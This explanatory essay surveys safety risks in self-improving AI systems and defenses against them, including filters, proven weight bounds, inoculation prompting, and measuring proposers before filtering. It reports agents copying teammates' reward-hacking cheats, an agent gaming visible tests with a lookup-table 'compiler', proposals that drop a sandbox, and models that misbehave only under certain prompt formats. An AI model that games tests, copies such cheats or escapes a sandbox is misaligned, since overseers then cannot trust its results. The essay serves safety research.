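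Tools make such lessons easier to repeat. If the agent turns its workaround into a reusable repair tool, later tasks can call the tool without retrieving the original memory. Gong and colleagues add that a model trained on records of those tasks may learn the workaround, in which case deleting the tool would not remove it.

A new workflow can weaken safety even when every part behaves as before. Suppose a model refuses one kind of harmful request 90% of the time. To score better on programming tasks, the agent adopts a workflow that sends each request to five copies of the model and returns the first working program. If the copies decide independently, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, instead of 10%. The new workflow contains no instructions about harmful requests, and a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks would show only the improvement in programming.

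The largest studies of what agents learn from a record examined groups of agents, not single agents that modify themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, much as a proposer reads an archive. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone.

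The habit also carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a different problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Some might have cheated anyway, since 33% did so without any example when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. But Vaid also ran experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied it even when the label said "rejected". A self-improving system that archives its failures so that the proposer can learn from them may therefore also be storing cheats for the proposer to copy.

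A self-improving system can learn unsafe habits from contaminated evaluation tasks, and those habits can persist in its later versions, as Roesner and Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) showed with a poisoned benchmark.

### Are these all failures of the filter?

None of these habits would matter if the filter stopped every unsafe change, so a critic could argue that engineers should improve the filter and not worry about where proposals come from.

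The critic is right that better checks can catch many unsafe changes. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build software such as databases and compilers. The agents could see tests of each feature but not a second set of tests that combined the features. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, yet Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of answers to the visible tests. Much of the gap may come from features that failed to work together rather than from gaming the tests, but hidden tests catch both. Similarly, a reviewer who knew what to look for could spot a repair tool that skips permission checks, and a filter could test a new workflow with harmful requests.

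Subliminal learning is different because no single example contains anything wrong. Suppose 10% of a normal model's number sequences start with a 7, and 11% of a cheating model's do. A reviewer who sees one sequence that starts with a 7 learns almost nothing about which model wrote it. In 10,000 sequences, the reviewer would expect 1,000 starting with a 7 from the normal model and 1,100 from the cheating one, and chance would rarely move either count by more than about 60. The evidence is in the whole set, so a filter that approves examples one at a time will miss it.

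Real data can carry a preference in this way. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as before but the order had no meaning. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in their Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in their OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also notes that shuffling the numbers had destroyed the effect in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. A reviewer comparing whole sets would therefore not always know which pattern to check, and would also need comparison data from a trustworthy version of the same model.

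Stricter checks of content do not solve this. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favorite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. A preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Dang and colleagues found that neither their word filter nor a language model that inspected each record prevented the deletion habit from passing on. The word filter added to the problem by removing so many of the deleting teacher's records, leaving as few as 64 out of 400, that the remaining records formed their own pattern. An inspector reading one record at a time can miss such a pattern. Another approach is data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior, but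 *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that it does not filter out subliminal learning reliably.

The reviewer in Vaid's experiments was right to reject the cheats, but they still did harm because they stayed where other agents could read them.

The critic could reply that a filter should test the whole updated system, not just the change. This would catch much more, including many subliminal traits, provided that the tests trigger the relevant behavior. They might easily fail to do so for the student that sometimes answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Suppose one test prompt in 50 contains a female name. The student answers 23.5% of those in French, or about 0.5% of all prompts, so a test with 100 prompts would miss the habit 62% of the time, and one with 500 would miss it about 10% of the time. A test without female names would always miss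 it.

French is easy to notice, but a habit of leaving a subtle weakness in code written for one particular customer would be caught only if the tests included that customer and someone recognized the weakness. An engineer who knew about the habit could design a test for it, but the change under review would not reveal it.

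## Making proposals safer before any check

An engineer can make unsafe changes rarer among the proposals or make them impossible to propose. If a better instruction cuts the unsafe share of proposals from 1% to 0.01%, but the system makes a hundred times as many proposals, the filter still receives the same number of unsafe ones. A longer search can't produce unsafe changes that the system has no way to express.

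### Limits on files and size

*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended Hyperagents with a shared record of which changes helped and which hurt. In each generation, three meta-agents each write a patch, and a short program discards any patch that breaks its rules. A patch must apply cleanly, change at least one of the agent's two main source files, and leave those files able to compile. It must also add or remove between 5 and 300 lines in them. The system then picks one of the remaining patches at random and evaluates it.

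Under these rules, a patch that changes one permitted file may also create other files, and the program neither compiles those files nor counts their lines. Five new lines in a permitted file could therefore load a new module of 5,000 lines. Bhutani and colleagues call the rules a "sanity filter" and rely on a sandbox for containment. An engineer who wanted an enforced boundary could make every other file read-only to the proposer.

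A size limit makes an edit quicker to review but not necessarily safer, since changing one word can turn off a certificate check. It also forces the agent to split a large reorganisation into steps that each leave the agent working, and MetaShare's minimum of five lines rules out a one-line repair. Bhutani and colleagues did not test whether the size limit made any difference.

### Weight changes inside a proven boundary

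Mathematics can sometimes show that a small enough change to a model's weights is safe. Scrivens (2026) tests this in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, using neural networks that steer a simulated robot around obstacles.

Suppose the robot's path never comes closer to an obstacle than a margin m. Suppose also that moving the weights by a distance d shifts the path by at most L × d, where L is a constant. If d is less than

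r = m / L

the path shifts by less than m, so the robot still misses every obstacle. All the weights within distance r of the original form a ball, and the filter only has to measure a distance.

In one experiment with 240 weights, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. Scrivens first used random changes that moved the weights by about 0.15, roughly 21 times the radius, and only about 19% of the changed networks were safe. When Scrivens made the changes about 30 times smaller, all 500 proposals fell inside the ball and were safe.

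Small steps limit progress, so the system can build a chain of balls. When it nears the edge of one, it tests the latest network thoroughly and draws a new ball around it. On a simulated arm, a chain of ten balls raised the average reward by 4.31 points, with no unsafe changes in any of five runs.

The guarantee depends on L being a true upper limit. Scrivens calculates such a limit for networks with up to 17,408 weights, but the radius of the proven ball shrinks from 0.0021 with 240 weights to 0.00003 with 17,408. In the chained experiments, Scrivens instead estimates L from sample changes and multiplies the estimate by 2.5. When Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. A true upper limit and a complete safety test would together have prevented this.

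The constants are also estimates for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Scrivens trained a LoRA adapter on this model for 200 steps. The ball covered 158 steps, so only 42 needed a full safety test, which cut the testing time from about 100 minutes to 21. However, a ball can preserve only the kind of safety that its test measures. The model passed every test when each had only ten adversarial prompts, but with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full tests failed and the finished model did not count as safe.

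### A limit on the models a system can reach

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider every predictor a system could reach by modifying itself. They measure the capacity of this set by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its predictors can label in every possible way.

A system might classify points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. With a polynomial of degree 9, it can reproduce any labels on ten points, even random ones, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that it has learned anything. If the system raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, its capacity can grow without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that learning from a limited sample is reliable for every possible distribution of data if and only if the whole family of predictors the system can reach has finite capacity.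 Limiting capacity at each step is not enough, because a family with a single predictor has zero capacity, yet an endless collection of such families can together fit anything.

They propose a rule with two conditions. The new predictor must belong to a family, fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most K. Its error on held-out data must also be lower than the old predictor's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which held-out error and true error are likely to differ for any member of the family, and τ is the improvement the engineer requires. The true error then falls by at least τ:

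new true error ≤ new held-out error + ε ≤ old held-out error − ε − τ ≤ old true error − τ

The drawback is that ε grows roughly as √(K/n), where n is the number of held-out examples. If ε equals √(K/n), with K at 100 and n at 10,000, then ε is 10 percentage points, and the rule rejects any change that lowers the error by less than 20 points. With a million examples, the threshold falls to 2 points. Large neural networks have far higher capacities, so the rule would reject nearly every change to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often learn much better than worst-case theory predicts, but argue that this isn't guaranteed for a system that can keep expanding the set of models it can reach.

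The theorem concerns reliable learning, not harm, so a family of two predictors has very little capacity even if one of them is dangerous. The rule also offers no protection if the system can freely rewrite it, so Wang and colleagues require that the rule either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the limit.

### Instructions and shared lessons

Instructions take much less work than proofs. An engineer can ask the proposer for general improvements, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so that it is less likely to write a fix for one test. MetaShare also hides the task from a language model called the auditor. Every ten generations, the auditor reads the code that earlier changes added, with the names of tasks, benchmarks and programming languages removed. It lists general kinds of mechanism that are missing, and the system tells the meta-agents to try one.

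On the Polyglot programming exercises, the full system solved 45% and a version without the auditor solved 30%. Most of the gap came from one idea, switching the task agent to a different language model. In runs that kept the original model, the auditor raised the score only from 30% to 34%. Bhutani and colleagues measured accuracy, not reward hacking, and say the auditor is not a safety control.

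Prohibitions also have limited effects. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played three puzzle games in which they could find the hidden solution or exploit a bug. Models still cheated in some games when the prompt explicitly forbade it. Similarly, in the STOP experiment, a warning did not reduce the share of proposals that dropped the sandbox.

A record of past failures can also steer a proposer away from safety. MetaShare shows its meta-agents the changes that lowered the score most and labels them as harmful. If one branch adds a permission check that lowers the score by 2 points, the record could discourage every other branch from adding permission checks. Attaching the descriptions to the wrong failures lowered the Polyglot score from 45% to 38%, so the meta-agents do use this information. Bhutani and colleagues recommend keeping designated kinds of change out of the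 list of failures or scoring them by a separate measure.

### Training under a different prompt

Training can change a model's habits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a coding model that sometimes found the published fix for a bug instead of working out its own. In each case, the developers had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, rewrite that step and continue from the task description. They added the corrected records to the model's training and report that its alignment improved. They still prepared the training environments to prevent such leaks and audited the model throughout reinforcement learning.

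Correcting records requires finding the faulty ones. Inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, leaves the records as they are and changes the training prompts. Suppose a coding agent's training data includes solutions that work only on the visible tests. The engineer adds a request for such solutions to every training prompt and removes it when the agent is deployed. Because cheating follows the instructions during training, the model is less likely to learn to cheat by default.

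Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by training GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though it still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behavior. They also found early signs that the method blocks subliminal learning, which would help an engineer who trains an agent on data from a suspect predecessor, if the engineer knew which trait to name in the prompt.

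In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B only on solutions that had the test's answer written into them. The model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions when trained with inoculation than without it. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model was better at the task than before training.

The wording matters. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond". They recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behavior in the model before training. In four cases, the correlation between the strength of this effect and the later benefit ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The advice failed in a fifth case because none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat. *Inoculation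 Adapters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with harmful advice, possibly because the original model refused to give it.

Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behavior.

Inoculation can also fill a self-improvement loop with proposals that cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used inoculation while training two Qwen models by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles whose test file they could alter. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the added sentence in the prompt and almost never without it. This is a good result if the training attempts are thrown away. But if a coding agent's training attempts are also its proposed changes, nearly all of them would be cheats, and any that passed the filter would go into the system.

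Recontextualization avoids this by generating data with one prompt and training on it with another. Wichers and colleagues attribute an early use of it in reinforcement learning to Ariana Azarbal and colleagues. The coding agent could write its proposals under an ordinary prompt, or one that forbids cheating, and then train on them as if the prompt had allowed cheating. Suppose the agent cheats in 5% of its proposals under the ordinary prompt and 60% under the permissive one. The loop would then have to handle cheating in only 5% of proposals, and training would still link that cheating to a permission the agent never receives in use.

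*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach. Its prompts include a label describing how the answer will be evaluated, so the model can learn how good behavior under weak evaluation relates to good behavior under stronger evaluation. Its two experiments are deliberately small.

The main doubt about inoculation is that it may hide a fault instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the training instruction, even when the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when the models trained on their own output or on examples with reasoning, as they would in most reinforcement learning. An engineer who inoculates a proposer should therefore test it with prompts that resemble the inoculation, including prohibitions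 such as "do not loosen the tests".

### Several proposers

Different models tend to make different mistakes, so using several makes it less likely that every candidate has the same flaw. Taking more samples from one model may not reduce that risk. MetaShare's three meta-agents use one model with different amounts of randomness, and without the shared record they reached 28% on Polyglot, the same as a single meta-agent.

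A mixture of models can produce any unsafe change that at least one of its members can. Suppose 1% of the proposals from each of two models are unsafe, and 10% of those from a third. If each model writes one candidate, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 12%. Three candidates from one of the safer models would have about a 3% chance. If the unsafe change also scores best, adding the third model makes the system about four times as likely to choose one. An engineer should measure how often each model proposes unsafe changes before adding it to the mixture.

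Asking for unfamiliar ideas carries a similar risk. MetaShare's developers did not anticipate the switch to a different language model. Both versions of the system were allowed to make it, but only the one with the auditor did. The switch raised the score, but the same request for missing kinds of mechanism could lead the proposer to a harmful change it would otherwise be very unlikely to suggest. Bhutani and colleagues advise users to log the auditor's requests, treat them as untrusted and block some kinds.

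### Is it better to improve the filter?

Some researchers would put nearly all this effort into the filter. They argue that a strong search will eventually find whatever the filter permits, so making unsafe proposals rarer only delays the problem. Checking a solution is also often easier than producing one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike adds that a second model can help people check. People are poor at finding every bug in a large program, but if the model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

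John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that checking is easy enough to rely on. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of his disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to this point. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate work to an AI system and inspect the results, but otherwise they may never notice the flaws, much as people overlook defects in their household goods.

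In mathematics, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. The idea that checking is easier comes partly from a class of problems called NP, which includes sudoku. Computer scientists define NP as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it provides little evidence about other problems.

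Defenders of checking reply that a checker doesn't have to judge every program, because it can reject anything unclear and require a version with a proof. This works only if the proposer can produce changes that are easy to check, so the source of the changes is still important. Defenders also point out that noticing a refrigerator's flaws is easier than building a better one. That is true, but checking can be easier than building and still be too hard for the checker.

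When a proposed change is meant to make a function run faster, the old function supplies the right answers, so a filter can compare the two versions on any number of inputs. If the new version is wrong on one input in 1,000, 10,000 random tests have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing the error. A fault that appears on only one input could escape random tests, but a proof that the two versions are equivalent would rule it out. For this kind of change, an engineer should put most of the effort into the filter.

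Even here, the filter must test the right property. Suppose the function checks passwords, and the faster version stops at the first wrong character. It gives the same answers, but an attacker can now time it to learn how many characters are correct. A reviewer who knows about timing attacks would catch this flaw, which comparing outputs can't reveal.

A change to training data is much harder to check, because the harm may appear only in the trained model and only in some situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and trained two models on the mixture. They then asked the models general questions, either normally or with an instruction to format the answer like code:

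| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned answers, normal format | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A filter that used only the normal questions would have accepted models that gave misaligned answers at least a quarter of the time when the format changed. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes that included a poisonous ingredient. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The researchers also could not reliably repair such models afterwards. Models trained on insecure code still gave some misaligned answers to prompts resembling code, even after further training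 on 10,000 examples of good behavior.

A careful reader could have found the insecure code and the poisonous recipes before training, but in subliminal learning no single example reveals the problem. The source of the data then matters more than the filter. An engineer can record which model wrote each example, exclude data from models that have cheated, and prefer data from an unrelated model. These restrictions could slow a system's improvement by keeping it from learning from its own best output. The trained model still needs its own safety tests.

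The argument about strong search applies to measures that make unsafe proposals rarer, such as instructions and training, but not to blocking the proposer from writing to certain files.

### Measuring a proposer on its own

To find out whether any of these measures works, an engineer has to look at proposals before the filter removes any. The engineer can save the system's state and records, run the proposer many times with its normal prompt, and install none of the results. The prompt should be exactly the same because models can behave well in a test that looks different from their usual work. Reviewers then label each proposal as safe or unsafe, using stronger checks than the loop's own filter, such as hidden tests and a close reading of the code.

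Measuring the share of unsafe proposals precisely takes a large sample. If none of n proposals is unsafe, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/n. That means 300 proposals with none unsafe for a bound of 1%, and 30,000 for a bound of 0.01%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% after an update, the engineer needs about 2,300 proposals from each version. A language model could label most of these, and people could check a random sample of its labels to estimate its errors.

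A proposer's behavior depends on the records it reads, so the engineer should repeat the measurement with a record that contains an accepted cheat, one that contains a rejected cheat, and one from a benchmark with a known fault.

The engineer should also record each kind of unsafe proposal separately and run all of them through the filter. In the earlier example of a coding agent that trained on its own accepted changes, the unsafe share of proposals fell after one round, but the chance that a proposal was unsafe and passed the filter rose from 0.6% to about 1.9%.

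The engineer has to repeat the measurement after each accepted change, since the change may affect the proposer or its records. To separate these effects, the engineer can run both the old and new proposers on the old records and then on the new ones. If the share of unsafe proposals rises with the new records for both proposers, the records are the cause, and restoring the old proposer would not help.

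This comparison covers only the next proposal. To measure longer effects, Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations. Two copies of the system start from the same state with the same budget, one using the old improvement procedure and the other the revised one. Counting the unsafe proposals from each copy would show whether the revision makes the system more dangerous over several rounds.

Measuring after every change takes a lot of work, and a faster search makes it harder to keep up. MetaShare reached its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer generations than Hyperagents, which leaves people less time to notice a problem. Bhutani and colleagues therefore recommend basing the amount of inspection on how much the system has changed rather than how many rounds it has run. An engineer could sample a few hundred proposals after adding a line to an instruction file, and many thousands only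 after changing the proposer itself.
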